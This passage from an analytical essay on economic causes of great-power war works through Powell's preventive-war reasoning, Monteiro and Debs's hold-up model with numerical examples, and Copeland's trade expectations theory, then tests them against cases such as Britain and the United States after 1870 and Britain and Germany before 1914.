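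Powell also describes how the expense of deterrence can motivate war. A state that must pay indefinitely to deter an attack may prefer to try once to eliminate the threat, if the war would cost less than the arms. This motive seems especially relevant to a country whose rival has a faster-growing economy, because the rival can afford a larger army every year and so becomes more expensive to deter.

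### Why a dependent state might attack

In a preventive war model, the prize to be divided already exists. Monteiro and Debs start earlier, when a state decides how much to invest in producing it. In a hold-up problem between states, one state under-invests because it expects a stronger one to seize or block the gains, much as a tenant farmer drains less of a field if he expects his landlord to raise the rent once it is drained.

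The model has two players. The challenger needs foreign resources or markets to grow, and the hegemon is strong enough to control the challenger's access to them. The challenger moves first by investing. The hegemon then either proposes a division of the output or declares war. If it proposes a division, the challenger accepts or fights. After a peaceful agreement, the hegemon can still extract a further transfer, up to a limit, for example through tariffs or sanctions. If there is a war, the winner takes the current output and all later output, and both sides pay for the war in every period from then on.

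For example, suppose that an investment of *I* produces output worth 2√*I*. Increasing investment is worthwhile until one more unit would add only one unit of output, which happens at *I* = 1. Output is then 2, and the surplus after subtracting the investment is 1. The winner of a war would invest this much, because nobody could take the gains away.

In peace, the hegemon offers the challenger only what the challenger could expect from fighting. A challenger with a 0.6 chance of winning therefore keeps, in effect, 60 percent of whatever it produces, minus a war cost that does not depend on how much it invests. If it invested the full amount of 1, it would produce 2 and keep 1.2, for a net gain of 0.2. It does best by investing only 0.36, which lets it produce 1.2 and keep 0.72, for a net gain of 0.36. The two states' combined surplus is then 1.2 minus 0.36, or 0.84.

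A challenger with a 0.3 chance of winning invests even less. If it invested fully, it would spend 1 and keep 0.6, a loss of 0.4. It instead invests 0.09 and produces 0.6, so the joint surplus is only 0.51.

Peace therefore wastes 0.16 per period when the challenger is fairly strong and 0.49 when it is weak. War occurs if the waste from peace exceeds the losses from war. Fighting in the first of two periods cannot recover the investment that the challenger has already failed to make, so it saves only the second period's waste. If leaders value the second period at nine-tenths of the first (a discount factor of 0.9), the losses from war, which the two sides bear in both periods, have a total weight of 1.9.

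| | Challenger with a 0.6 chance of winning | Challenger with a 0.3 chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Investment in peace | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Joint surplus in peace | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Waste compared with full investment | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| War follows if combined costs per period are below | about 0.076 (0.9 × 0.16 ÷ 1.9) | about 0.232 (0.9 × 0.49 ÷ 1.9) |

If war cost the two sides 0.15 per period, the stronger challenger would remain at peace but, surprisingly, the weaker one would fight, even though it is more likely to lose. Weakness makes both war and peace worse for a state, because a state that cannot threaten convincingly has to accept poor terms in peacetime and stops building things that others will take.

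The result depends heavily on assuming that victory ends the waste immediately and completely. An invader may find the mines flooded, or may be unable to ship the product home, as Japan was after it took the Dutch oilfields. If victory recovered only half the lost surplus, war with the weaker challenger would occur only if combined costs were below 0.116, instead of 0.232.

### What limits the hegemon

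Monteiro and Debs name two things that make a hold-up less severe. The first is international institutions, which can make singling out one country more damaging to the powerful state that does it. Members of the World Trade Organization, for example, have agreed to rules that have this effect. The second is a sphere of influence, a region whose resources and markets a state already controls, which leaves less for the hegemon to cut off. The United States and the Soviet Union each had a large sphere and traded little with the other's, so neither could do much to restrict the other's growth. Monteiro and Debs think this gave them little economic reason to fight.

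These limits matter less in the mathematics than in the argument. In the two-period model, they reduce the maximum transfer the hegemon can take after an agreement, but the size of that transfer does not affect the threshold for war. A hegemon that will take more afterwards must offer more beforehand, because the challenger compares the final result with what it could get by fighting.

The transfer matters when wealth adds to military power. The hegemon then has a further reason to seize the challenger's income, because doing so weakens the challenger in the next period. Monteiro and Debs show that a lasting peace with full investment is possible only if the shift a seizure causes in the challenger's chance of winning, multiplied by the surplus, is no greater than the combined cost of war. Suppose the surplus is 1 and a seizure would reduce the challenger's chance from 0.6 to 0.5. Such a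 peace then requires combined costs of at least 0.1 per period. If trade rules halved the effect of the seizure, the minimum would fall to 0.05.

Monteiro and Debs acknowledge that an institution would worsen the hold-up if it made it easier for the hegemon to organise a joint exclusion. A sphere of influence has a different drawback, because a state without one usually has to take it from somebody else. According to a review from Air University, Copeland argues in his later book, *A World Safe for Commerce*, that great powers inevitably try to extend their economic reach beyond the regions they already dominate, and that this eventually brings them into conflict.

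### Which side starts the war

In the preventive war model, the declining state attacks, and the rising state has a strong incentive to wait until it is stronger. Monteiro and Debs conclude instead that a weak challenger may go to war even while its power is growing, because its decision depends on how badly its weakness will hold it back in the next period. In their two-period model, its chance of winning today does not affect the threshold for going to war.

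The table below applies both models to the same pair of states. The challenger has a 0.3 chance of winning a war today, and the rows show its chance in the next period. The preventive war example counts the cost of a war once and the hold-up example counts it in every period, so the columns are better compared by the direction in which their numbers change than by the size of the numbers.

| Challenger's chance in the next period | Preventive war by the hegemon if combined costs are below | War over the hold-up if combined costs are below |
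|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | never | 0.232 |
| 0.5 | never | 0.118 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.043 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.005 |

A faster rise makes a preventive war more likely and a war over a hold-up less likely. A challenger that will soon be strong can expect good terms without fighting, but its growing strength frightens the hegemon. Knowing that a country is catching up is therefore not enough to tell whether the risk of war is increasing. That depends on whether the leading state fears the challenger's future strength or the poorer state finds its current situation intolerable.

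Part of the difference comes from what the two models allow states to concede. In the preventive war example, the rising state can hand over no more than the current prize. Monteiro and Debs let it offer unlimited concessions on other issues, so it can always concede enough to keep a frightened hegemon from attacking, and the preventive motive disappears. Real governments can usually find something else to offer, but only up to a point.

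The Second World War is the main historical evidence for the idea that weak, rising states start wars. Monteiro and Debs calculate that Germany's economy grew from 31 percent of America's in 1929 to 43 percent in 1938, and Japan's from 15 percent in 1929 to 23 percent in 1940. Both countries went to war with the United States while they were gaining on it. The political scientist A. F. K. Organski, an early student of power transitions, had already observed that the weaker side started almost all the major wars of the twentieth century.

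The hold-up model fits Japan fairly well, because an American decision did cut it off, but it fits Germany less well. Monteiro and Debs point out that American lenders lent Germany 27 billion marks between 1921 and 1931, more than the 19.1 billion it owed in reparations over those years. When the lending stopped, the German economy collapsed, and the Nazis blamed dependence on foreigners. Hitler concluded that Germany needed an empire in eastern Europe to match the scale of the United States. In April 1939 Roosevelt offered to discuss free trade if Hitler would promise not to attack a list of more than thirty countries, but Monteiro and Debs argue that no American president could have made such an offer irreversible.

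That is true, but American pressure was largely a response to German conquest, and Hitler had planned the destruction of the Soviet Union in the 1920s. It is hard to believe that a reliable American promise of loans and markets would have satisfied him. Monteiro and Debs say only that economic motives were among the causes of the war.

The two fears can also reinforce each other. If the hegemon expects the challenger's wealth to become military power, it may restrict the challenger's growth, which gives the challenger a reason to fight. Monteiro and Debs show how this can make war a self-fulfilling prophecy. A hegemon that expects war takes all it can now. The challenger expects to lose its gains, so it invests too little to make peace worth keeping.

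### Trade expectations

In Copeland's trade expectations theory, a single government can have both fears, because losing access to trade may cause its country to fall behind. Copeland (2022) explains in *When Trade Leads to War* that trade makes a great power richer and eventually stronger, but also vulnerable to an embargo. Leaders accept this vulnerability as long as they expect trade to continue. If they come to expect restrictions, they foresee economic and then military decline, and may use force to secure the goods and markets they need.

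Current trade levels can therefore be misleading. In his contribution to McAllister and colleagues, Copeland says Germany traded heavily between 1900 and 1914 but had reason to think that others would cut it off. The United States and the Soviet Union traded very little in 1972, yet hopes of more trade gave both a reason to improve relations. Liberals who measure current trade would misjudge both cases.

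Copeland measures a country's dependence as the gap between its output with trade and its output after a cut-off. In his example, a country produces 110 with trade and 85 if the trade stops, so its dependence is 25. If its partner's output would fall only from 107 to 95, the partner's dependence is 12. The more dependent country has to watch for signs that the other might use its advantage.

Shea objected that the economy could recover to its original level of 100. Copeland replied that leaders care about their position relative to others. If recovery takes five years, and three other powers have meanwhile grown to 115, 120 and 130, a government worried about national survival will take little comfort in returning to 100.

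This answers Shea's point about recovery, but it also changes the nature of the threat. The country at 100 can still feed its people and supply its army, but the cut-off has caused its economic displacement. If military strength simply follows output, the country's loss of relative strength is not very large. At the moment of the cut-off, its share of the combined output of itself and its partner falls from about 51 to 47 percent. After five years, it has 43 percent of the combined output of itself and the largest rival. By Powell's rule, changes of this size would lead to war only if the expected losses from fighting were fairly small. A cut-off is much more dangerous when it stops the supply of something vital, like fuel.

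Shea also questioned Copeland's assumption that leaders value the future as much as the present. This assumption greatly affects both earlier examples. If leaders value the next period less than three-quarters as much as this one, the declining state whose chance falls from 0.7 to 0.3 never attacks. If they value it half as much, the threshold for war with the weaker challenger falls from 0.232 to about 0.163. Copeland replied that a theory has to start from simple assumptions, which historians can relax when they study a particular government.

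The less dependent state also faces a dilemma. Maass asked why it would trade with a country that gains more from the exchange and might later turn against it. Copeland thinks trade gives that country a reason to behave well, and that it may never catch up anyway. But he also warned in 2022 that an open trade policy can help a rival become a long-term threat, while restrictions can convince the rival that others mean to keep it down. He has since built these ideas into a broader theory of foreign policy he calls "dynamic realism" (City Journal's *How Commerce Drives Foreign Policy*).

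### Copeland's forty case periods

Copeland tested the theory on 40 periods between 1790 and 1991 in which great powers went to war, came close to it or ended a long rivalry. Fordham reports that Copeland claimed to have found support in 86.7 percent of cases. Copeland replied that this figure applies only to the 30 periods in which economic interdependence played an important part. Among all 40, the figure is 65 percent. Both percentages correspond to 26 periods that support the theory.

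The competing theories did worse by Copeland's count. The liberal argument that trade makes war too costly helped explain 7 percent of the 40 periods, and the realist argument that dependence itself drives states to expand helped explain 28 percent. He counted partial explanations as well as decisive ones, so a single period could support more than one theory.

Fordham doubted that one scholar could judge so many cases reliably. Copeland studied some in great depth and settled others in a few sentences. For the wars of the French Revolution, he relied on two works by other political scientists. The percentages also depend on how the cases are divided, with the Cold War counted as 11 periods and the Napoleonic Wars as one. Copeland answered that he had given three criteria for dividing the periods, and that he had treated the Napoleonic Wars as a single case because they supported his theory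 and he did not want to count them several times. He had spent little time on cases where historians agreed that trade was unimportant, and had counted those cases as support for his opponents. These choices make deliberate bias less likely, but the scores still depend on one author's reading of the evidence.

Another objection, which Monteiro and Debs make citing Snyder, is that studies like Copeland's do not trace leaders' expectations to objective features of the international system. Without that link, a historian may have to infer from a country's aggression that its leaders had become pessimistic. Copeland's book does list six influences on expectations, including the behaviour of third countries and political changes within a trading partner. In his reply to the reviewers, he describes how the United States Congress damaged Soviet hopes of trade between 1972 and 1974. These influences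 are real, but there are enough of them that it would be difficult to predict when leaders will lose confidence. Copeland accepts that nobody can survey dead statesmen and relies on documents to show what they thought.

Monteiro and Debs offer a simpler source, the hegemon's ability to restrict access. An observer can partly assess this ability from trade rules and spheres of influence before a crisis begins. But their theory has been tested much less, and its main evidence is two decisions for war made within a few days of each other in December 1941.

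Copeland's account of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine shows that his theory can explain aggression by either the more or the less dependent trading partner, which makes it hard to refute with a single case. Before the invasion, the European Union bought about 40 percent of its natural gas from Russia, and Copeland thinks this encouraged President Vladimir Putin to expect a weak response. Putin also had reason to fear that Ukraine would develop the gasfields discovered there in 2010 and weaken Russia's hold over European customers. Copeland treats these as secondary motives. Still, Russia was the less dependent partner and feared losing its leverage over others, while Japan was the more dependent one and feared the leverage others had over it.

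Fordham's most damaging criticism is still that Copeland omitted calm relationships. Copeland addressed this in the book by examining the years before each crisis to see whether tension rose as expectations worsened. He also included some periods of improving relations, such as the détente of the early 1970s, but even these were episodes in long rivalries. In his reply to the reviewers, he defended at length how he chose and divided his cases, but he did not directly answer the point about calm relationships.

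Studying only crises cannot show how often pessimism about trade leads to one. Suppose, hypothetically, that such pessimism contributed to 26 crises, as Copeland's count might suggest, but that leaders felt the same pessimism on 104 other occasions when no crisis followed. It would then have led to a crisis only one time in five. Fordham also argued that Copeland's method would underestimate the importance of growing trade if it helped keep Britain and the United States at peace after 1896.

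## Britain and the United States: a commercial rivalry that stayed peaceful

In 1870 the British and American economies were almost the same size. By 1913 the American economy was 2.3 times the size of Britain's, and Britain had not fought to prevent it. This is the calm relationship that Fordham found missing from Copeland's evidence, and the usual example of a leading power letting another pass it. But Britain had several good reasons to keep the peace, which makes it hard to tell how much the type of economic threat mattered.

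### How fast the United States pulled ahead

Maddison (2003), in *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD*, estimated both countries' output in 1990 dollars, adjusted for differences in prices.

| | Britain, 1870 | Britain, 1913 | United States, 1870 | United States, 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output (billions of dollars) | 100 | 225 | 98 | 517 |
| Share of world output | 9.0% | 8.2% | 8.8% | 18.9% |
| Output per head (dollars) | 3,190 | 4,921 | 2,445 | 5,301 |
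| Population (millions) | 31 | 46 | 40 | 98 |

The American economy grew by 3.94 percent a year and the British by 1.90 percent. Britain lost its position without becoming poorer, since its output per head rose by 54 percent. Even its share of world output fell by less than one percentage point.

The change was sharper in manufacturing. Between 1880 and 1900 Britain's share of world manufacturing fell from 22.9 to 18.5 percent while the American share rose from 14.7 to 23.6 percent, according to Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide*. A table at Fordham University gives Britain 14.0 percent of world industrial production in 1913, behind Germany's 17.7, though it may define industry slightly differently. The economic historian Paul Bairoch also compared industrialisation per head, setting Britain in 1900 at 100. In his figures, which Macmillan reprints, Britain rose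 from 87 in 1880 to 115 in 1913, and the United States from 38 to 126.

Irwin (2001) compares the sources of American and British growth in *Tariffs and Growth in Late Nineteenth Century America*. The American population grew by 2.09 percent a year and the British by 1.21 percent, while the American stock of machines and commercial buildings grew more than three times as fast as Britain's. Efficiency, or output for a given amount of labour and capital, improved at almost the same rate in both countries (0.33 and 0.31 percent a year). The United States pulled ahead mainly because its population and stock of equipment grew faster, and Britain could hardly have prevented either.

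Historians disagree about when Americans became richer per person than the British. Stephen Broadberry had calculated that American output per worker overtook Britain's in the 1890s, and he and Irwin later revisited that estimate. *Measuring British Decline* (2005) puts the United States ahead in income per head by the 1870s and dates most of Britain's relative decline to 1905–1950. If that is right, much of the decline came during and between two world wars in which the Americans fought on Britain's side.

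By Maddison's figures, Britain's share of combined British and American output fell from 50 to 30 percent in 43 years, or a little under half a point a year. If each country's chance of winning a war had followed its share of output, Powell's rule implies that patient British leaders would have fought only if war destroyed less than about half of one percent of what was at stake. If the whole shift had happened at once, the threshold would have been about 17 percent. The theory of preventive war therefore predicts peace in this case without considering British trade.

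### American tariffs and British alarm

Trade between Britain and the United States made up 7 percent of world exports from 1870 to 1913, more than trade between any other two countries, according to *Anglo-American trade costs during the first era of globalization* (Varian, 2018). Britain let in nearly all goods duty-free, while the United States had one of the most protectionist tariffs in the world and rewrote it three times in the 1890s.

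Before 1890 Americans bought practically all their tinplate, the tin-coated metal sheet used for cans, from Britain. The McKinley tariff of that year raised the duty, American mills opened, and imports fell from $20.1 million in 1889–90 to $4.8 million ten years later. Varian cites Irwin's calculation that without the higher duty American production would probably have begun between 1898 and 1903. The tariff therefore seems to have brought forward Britain's loss of trade by about a decade.

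Britain's Board of Trade calculated that in 1902 the American tariff amounted to 73 percent of the value of British goods, whereas Varian's main estimate is 33 percent. Varian weighted each duty by what Britain sold to Americans, so a duty high enough to stop a trade has no effect on his average. The Board used the mix of goods that Britain sold to the whole world, because it wanted to count the trade that the tariff had destroyed.

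In 1902 the journalist Fred McKenzie published *The American Invaders*, a book about American goods in British life. The next year Joseph Chamberlain resigned from the cabinet to campaign for British tariffs, but his side lost the 1906 general election heavily. Lynch and Hoffman (2020), in *Past Eras of Great Power Competition*, write that Britain's leaders knew about the country's relative decline but could not persuade the interests attached to free trade to accept even a few selective tariffs. The geographer Hugill argues that the United States had waged a sustained economic struggle against Britain since 1861 and that Britain never retaliated with protection. His claim about protection is true of the years before 1914, but Britain adopted a general tariff in 1932.

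Retaliation might have achieved little anyway, because protection does not seem to have made the American economy large. Irwin argues that the tariff probably discouraged investment by making imported machinery more expensive. He also finds that the Americans overtook Britain in output per head because productivity grew in activities that faced no foreign competition. *How much did tariffs drive 19th century U.S. economic growth?* (Marginal Revolution, 2016) quotes estimates by the economist Yeo Joon Yoon that tariffs added only a little over one percentage point to the American share of world manufacturing between 1870 and 1913.

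### The Venezuela crisis

The two countries came closest to war in these years over a boundary in South America, which had almost nothing to do with their trade. Britain and Venezuela both claimed a large area on the western side of British Guiana (now Guyana), and the United States wanted Britain to submit the dispute to arbitration. On 20 July 1895 the Secretary of State, Richard Olney, wrote to the American ambassador in London about the dispute, declaring that the United States was "practically sovereign on this continent" (*The Olney Corollary*, Teaching American History). He also maintained that any European dominion in the Americas was unnatural and inexpedient, a claim that applied to British rule in Canada as well.

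Lord Salisbury, the prime minister and foreign secretary, rejected the argument. According to The Spectator's summary that December of his reply, he considered British rule in Canada and the West Indies natural and expedient. He also denied that the Monroe Doctrine, the American policy of opposing European expansion in the hemisphere, was part of international law. On the boundary, in a dispatch in the US State Department's published records, Britain dismissed Venezuela's reliance on its own 1830 constitution, arguing that a new state could not cancel earlier international arrangements by declaring where its territory lay.

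On 17 December President Grover Cleveland asked Congress to fund an American commission to decide where the boundary ran. If Britain then tried to take land beyond it, he said, the United States should resist. One Nebraska newspaper printed his message under the headline *Warning to Britain*. Rumours of war caused panic in New York and worry in London, according to Lynch and Hoffman.

Britain had a much stronger navy than the United States, but a war would have exposed Canada to invasion. The Guardian wrote that week that Canada would feel a war as immediately and severely as anywhere, and would have to spend money to protect itself against a sudden attack across the border. Lynch and Hoffman add that Britain had no powerful ally in the hemisphere. At the turn of the year, the British colonial official Leander Starr Jameson led a private raid on the Transvaal, a Boer republic in southern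 Africa. The German emperor congratulated the Transvaal's president on defeating the raiders, and the British public became angrier with Germany than with the United States.

On 9 February 1896 the ambassador telegraphed that Salisbury "readily" offered the American commission any information he had about the boundary, according to Guyana News' *Guyana's Western Border*. Britain agreed to arbitration later that year. McDonald (2012) writes in *From Rivalry to Friendship* that by the end of the dispute both countries realised war would be ruinous.

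*Great Britain and the United States in the Far East, 1895–1903* counts the Venezuelan boundary dispute as one of three complete American diplomatic victories over Britain in these years. The others concerned a canal across Central America and the boundary of Alaska. But the arbitrators gave Britain nine-tenths of the disputed Venezuelan land, according to the encyclopedia entry *Olney Corollary*, and nobody consulted Venezuela. Britain had conceded that Washington could demand arbitration in the Americas. This mattered for Britain's prestige but hardly altered the military balance. In Powell's model, states can safely make small concessions like this one. Britain also peacefully conceded control of the canal, which was riskier because American warships would one day use it to move between the oceans.

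### Navies, cables and oil after 1918

After the First World War, the naval balance looked likely to change much faster than the economic one. The United States had begun a huge warship programme in 1916, and Britain, which had spent much of its wealth on the war, could not match it. At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, Britain accepted a battle fleet no larger than the American one, and Japan was limited to three ships for every five allowed to each of them. The Americans also made Britain give up its alliance with Japan. Schake (2017), in *A Tale of Two Hegemons*, quotes the judgement that the conference worked because the United States threatened Britain with an arms race that would bankrupt it. She writes that by 1922 the British government worried more about American power than about Japanese power.

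This rapid shift in power was the kind that can cause a preventive war, and the two governments slowed it with a treaty. Battleships suited such an agreement unusually well because they took years to build and were nearly impossible to hide, so each side could expect to notice cheating before it became dangerous.

Hugill describes how the British and Americans competed in the 1920s and 1930s to control international transport, communications and the world's oil. Oil was the most dangerous of these because warships now burned it. But the two sides wanted foreign oilfields and their profits, and neither government cut off the other's fuel.

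Britain had lost the contest by 1945. Purdue (2018), reviewing Schake's *Safe Passage*, points out that Britain emerged from the Second World War heavily in debt to the United States and then had to abandon its imperial trading area and, gradually, most of its empire. Lynch and Hoffman attribute part of this to American distaste for colonial empires and to the commercial rules that Washington promoted after the war. Britain's economic losses from accommodation were large, though most came forty years or more after Salisbury had given way.

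### How often does an overtaking lead to war?

A. F. K. Organski set out power transition theory in *World Politics* (1958). He thought peace was most secure when one leading state and its allies were far stronger than everyone else. War became likely when a challenger dissatisfied with the existing international order drew level with the leader. Organski expected the challenger to start the war, whereas in Fearon's model the declining state attacks. Organski could explain the Anglo-American exception by saying that the United States was broadly satisfied with the order Britain had built.

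It is easier to call the United States a satisfied power in hindsight than it would have been in 1895. Olney's dispatch does not read like the work of one. Schake argues that once the United States became dominant, it acted as a revolutionary power and changed the rules to suit its own political values. If she is right, Britain let itself be overtaken by a country that would overturn much of its order. Perhaps the Americans were satisfied in 1900 and dissatisfied by 1945, but then a theory that relies on satisfaction must include a way to measure it in advance.

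The political scientist Graham Allison counted 16 cases since the late 1400s in which a rising power challenged an established one, 12 of which ended in war. Lynch and Hoffman compare his result with a volume edited by the military historian James Lacey, in which only 2 of 15 such rivalries avoided a major direct clash. Those two were the Cold War and Britain's accommodation of the United States.

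The main objection to both counts is that scholars chose famous rivalries already knowing how they ended. Rivalries that led to great wars are famous partly for that reason, and a peaceful overtaking may be left off the list. Allison's sample is also small. Even if his 16 cases were a random sample, 12 wars would be consistent with a true rate of anything from about 48 to 93 percent. The count by itself also cannot show that overtaking causes war, because great powers fought each other often in these centuries. Showing that would require a comparison with the rate of war between powers whose relative strength was stable.

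The result also depends on what counts as a transition and when it began. Allison includes the United States and Japan in 1941, although Japan's economy was then less than a quarter the size of America's. According to Purdue's summary, Schake's peaceful transition began in the early nineteenth century, but the United States declared war on Britain in 1812. An author who dated the transition from that year could count the leading example of a peaceful transition as one that involved war.

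### Why Britain did not fight

Most explanations of the peace fit the years around 1900, when relations were friendly. The harder tests are 1896, when the friendship had barely begun, and 1922, when it had cooled.

Many historians emphasise Britain's fear of Germany, which explains the canal and Alaska settlements well but cannot be the whole explanation. Lynch and Hoffman describe how the German naval programme led the War Office in the early 1900s to give less priority to planning for an American war. However, Germany passed the first law for its large new fleet in 1898, two years after Britain had given way over Venezuela, and by 1922 that fleet had been at the bottom of Scapa Flow for three years. German hostility over the Transvaal may still have made Salisbury settle sooner in 1896.

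The difficulty of fighting the United States fits both dates better. Britain could not easily defend Canada's long land border. British politicians gradually came to agree with naval analysts that the Americans could afford a navy Britain could never match. Lynch and Hoffman claim that great powers are most likely to fight when they think a shift in power against them is both permanent and intolerable. British leaders thought American growth was permanent, and this seems to have made them keener to settle.

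Schake offers an explanation for why British ministers found growing American strength tolerable. She argues that Britain became more democratic in the late nineteenth century while the United States conquered the West and acquired territory overseas, so each came to see the other as similar to itself. In her account, the United States became an enforcer of British interests in the Caribbean. Such a belief can reduce a commitment problem without a binding promise. If British ministers expected a stronger United States to want roughly what Britain wanted, they had less reason to fear how it would use its strength.

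Schake herself calls the outcome highly contingent and says the sense of being uniquely alike had faded by about 1920. The peace of the following decades therefore needs another explanation. *Great Britain and the United States in the Far East, 1895–1903* is more sceptical, and treats the supposed "mystic community of interest" as a reason the British hardly resented defeats caused by American power. It's difficult to choose between these accounts, because a government that has to give way will naturally prefer to believe it is yielding to a friend.

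Investors gained from peace too. British savers had invested heavily in American railways, and the panic in New York shows that the prospect of war alone could hurt American finance. This gave influential people in both countries a reason to urge caution. Such ties did not guarantee peace, however, since Britain and Germany also traded heavily before they went to war in 1914.

Finally, neither country threatened the other's vital supplies. Before the Civil War the United States had provided three-quarters of the cotton that British manufacturers used, according to The Diplomat's *U.S.-China*, and the war caused a shortage in the 1860s. But while the United States was overtaking Britain, American producers were eager to sell. American tariffs kept British goods out but didn't stop Britain from buying American ones. The United States had even less to fear, since it had a continent's land and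 raw materials and could sell freely in British ports. In Monteiro and Debs's terms, Britain had little power to hold back American growth and used little of that power.

If Washington had banned exports of cotton and grain to Britain in 1900, the similarity of the two societies would have counted for less, and investors might have lost their influence. But Canada would have been just as exposed and the German fleet just as worrying, and Britain could have looked for other suppliers. The British government would probably still have avoided war. At least two of the explanations, along with Powell's rule about slow decline, therefore predict peace whether or not the Americans were strangling Britain.

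The case is more useful as evidence against the claim that economic displacement is enough to cause a war, since few leading powers have lost as much ground to a single rival in forty years as Britain lost to the United States, and the two stayed at peace. It cannot prove that Britain stayed at peace because the rivalry was only commercial.

The answers to the four questions are mostly those one would expect of rivalry. Nobody imposed American growth on Britain, although Congress did impose the tariffs. The lost sales were not vital. The United States took decades to overtake Britain, which gave British firms time to find other customers, although ten years was very little time for a tinplate town to adjust. By the 1890s war could not have undone the change, because no victory Britain could plausibly win would have removed seventy million people and their farms and factories.

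Purdue notes that Lord Palmerston, as prime minister during the American Civil War, considered but rejected a policy that could have helped the Confederacy win and so devastated the United States as a rising power. This matters for the theory of preventive war because Britain passed up a chance to split a future rival in two. But the two economies were still roughly equal a few years later, and Palmerston may not have been considering how strong the United States would be by 1913.

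### American fears of Japan in the 1980s

American politicians worried about Japan in the 1980s much as British politicians had worried about the United States. On Maddison's figures, Japan's economy grew by 9.3 percent a year between 1950 and 1973, while America's grew by 3.9 percent. Over that period, Japan's economy rose from 11 to 35 percent of the size of America's. Japanese firms then took large shares of the American markets for cars, televisions and memory chips, but the rapid catch-up in total output was already mostly over. In 2001 Japan's economy was 33 percent the size of America's.

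The United States responded with trade pressure. Japan agreed to limit its car exports in 1981 and signed an agreement on semiconductors in 1986. The next year President Ronald Reagan accused Japan of breaking that agreement and put tariffs of 100 percent on $300 million worth of Japanese goods. Americans complained that the Japanese government kept its market closed, so they saw part of their loss as imposed by Japan. Little of what they lost was vital. Memory chips came closest, since a Pentagon advisory board warned in 1987 that American weapons were coming to depend on foreign semiconductors. But Japanese firms were trying to sell Americans more chips, and the United States had time to subsidise its own producers.

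Force would have made no sense as a remedy. Japan depended on American troops and nuclear weapons for its defence against the Soviet Union, so it had a strong reason to accept export limits it disliked. The United States feared Japan's economy but already had military bases throughout the country. The alliance makes it impossible to say how much the mildness of the economic threat also helped to rule out force.

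## Rivals who fought and cut-offs that were endured

Commercial rivals have fought each other, and some states have lived through cut-offs without attacking anyone. These cases are exceptions to the pattern suggested by Japan and Britain, in which cut-offs lead to war and commercial rivalry does not. Japan went to war after losing its oil, while Britain kept the peace after losing its economic lead to the United States.

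| | War | Peace |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial rivalry | England and the Dutch Republic, 1652; Britain and Germany, 1914 | Britain and the United States after 1895; the United States and Japan in the 1980s |
| Cut-off | Japan, 1941 | Britain without American cotton, 1861–65; the Arab oil embargo, 1973–74 |

The table sorts the cases by economic quarrel and outcome. Historians still dispute whether economic quarrels did much to cause the two wars between commercial rivals.

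### England and the Dutch Republic

In the mid-seventeenth century, Dutch ships carried much of Europe's trade. They were cheap to build and needed small crews, so English shipowners struggled to match Dutch freight rates. The Dutch advantage grew in 1648, when peace with Spain reopened Spanish ports to Dutch ships.

In October 1651 the English Parliament passed the Navigation Act, which allowed goods from Asia, Africa and America into England only in English ships, and European goods only in English ships or those of the country that produced them. The Dutch made much of their living by carrying and reselling other countries' goods, so the Act was plainly aimed at them. War began the following summer. Charles Wilson's *Profit and Power* (1957) is the classic account of it as a war about trade.

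However, the Dutch responded to the Act by sending ambassadors to London to ask for its repeal rather than by attacking, and it was England that declared the war. The peace treaty of 1654 left the Act in force, and the Dutch went on trading.

English motives are harder to judge. Early in 1651 the same government had proposed a close political union with the Dutch, an unlikely offer if it hoped to destroy their trade. Steven Pincus argues in *Protestantism and Patriotism* (1996) that Parliament's quarrel was religious and political, because its members thought that supporters of the House of Orange, which had married into the English royal family, were turning the Dutch against a fellow Protestant republic. When Oliver Cromwell made peace, he cared a great deal about keeping the Prince of Orange out of office. Writers often quote General George Monck's remark that England wanted more of the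 trade the Dutch had, but he made it before the next Anglo-Dutch war, in the 1660s.

Both explanations leave out how the shooting started. England was fighting an undeclared naval war with France, and English warships and privateers stopped Dutch ships to search them for French goods. By Jonathan Israel's count, they seized 140 Dutch merchant ships in 1651 and another 30 in January 1652. The Dutch decided to fit out 150 more warships and ordered Admiral Maarten Tromp to prevent searches. Parliament saw the new fleet as a threat. In May Tromp met an English fleet off Dover, and the two sides disputed whether the Dutch should lower their flags in salute, then fought.

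Commercial jealousy made many in London willing to see Dutch ships taken. But by 1652 the Dutch were losing ships and cargoes to armed seizure, which was closer to a partial blockade than to commercial rivalry. These seizures explain the Dutch rearmament better than the Navigation Act does.

In 1652, unlike in 1900, war could also undo a commercial loss. The Dutch advantage lay partly in ships, which a navy could capture, and the main Dutch route to the Atlantic ran along the English coast. By most estimates the English took more than a thousand Dutch merchant ships, including many of the cheap cargo carriers that English yards did not build. The gain did not last. England went to war with Spain in 1655, and much of the Spanish trade returned to the Dutch.

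### Britain and Germany before 1914

After Parliament tightened the rules on labelling in 1887, many goods in British shops carried the words "Made in Germany". In 1896 an alarmed journalist, Ernest Williams, used the phrase as the title of a book that listed the German toys, clothes and pencils in an ordinary British home. The next year the *Saturday Review*, a London weekly, claimed that every Englishman would be richer if Germany were destroyed.

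By 1913 Britain was Germany's best customer, taking about a seventh of its exports, and Germany was Britain's second-best after India. Norman Angell argued in *The Great Illusion* (1910) that a victor could not capture a modern country's trade, because doing so would ruin its own customers and debtors. British alarm over goods "Made in Germany" had faded by then, as British exports were booming. In June 1914 the two governments agreed on a German railway to Baghdad, and British warships were visiting the German port of Kiel when a Serb nationalist shot the heir to the Austrian throne.

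British business did not push for war in the summer of 1914, and leading bankers pleaded with ministers to stay out. On 3 August the foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, answered an economic argument against war by telling the House of Commons that Britain would suffer only a little more by fighting than by standing aside, since its trade with the continent would stop either way. Britain declared war the next day, after Germany invaded Belgium on its way to France.

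The American comparison also counts against a commercial explanation. By 1913 the United States had outgrown Britain by far more than Germany had, and its tariffs shut out British goods at least as harshly as Germany's did. If lost trade had decided whom Britain fought, the United States would have been the likelier enemy. Lynch and Hoffman compare Britain's rivalries with Germany, the United States and France, and the American rivalry with Japan. All four had an economic side, but only the Anglo-American one ended without a war.

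The German navy worried British governments far more than German exports did. Germany's fleet was based a day's sail from the English coast, and Britain imported about four-fifths of its wheat, so a defeat at sea would have exposed it to strangulation in the strict sense. Britain responded by building more ships, bringing squadrons home, and settling its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and Russia in 1907. By 1914 it had largely won the race, with about 29 modern battleships and battlecruisers to Germany's 17, and Germany had begun to spend more on its army instead. The naval race helps explain why Britain took France's side, but it does not explain why war came in 1914, when the danger at sea was receding.

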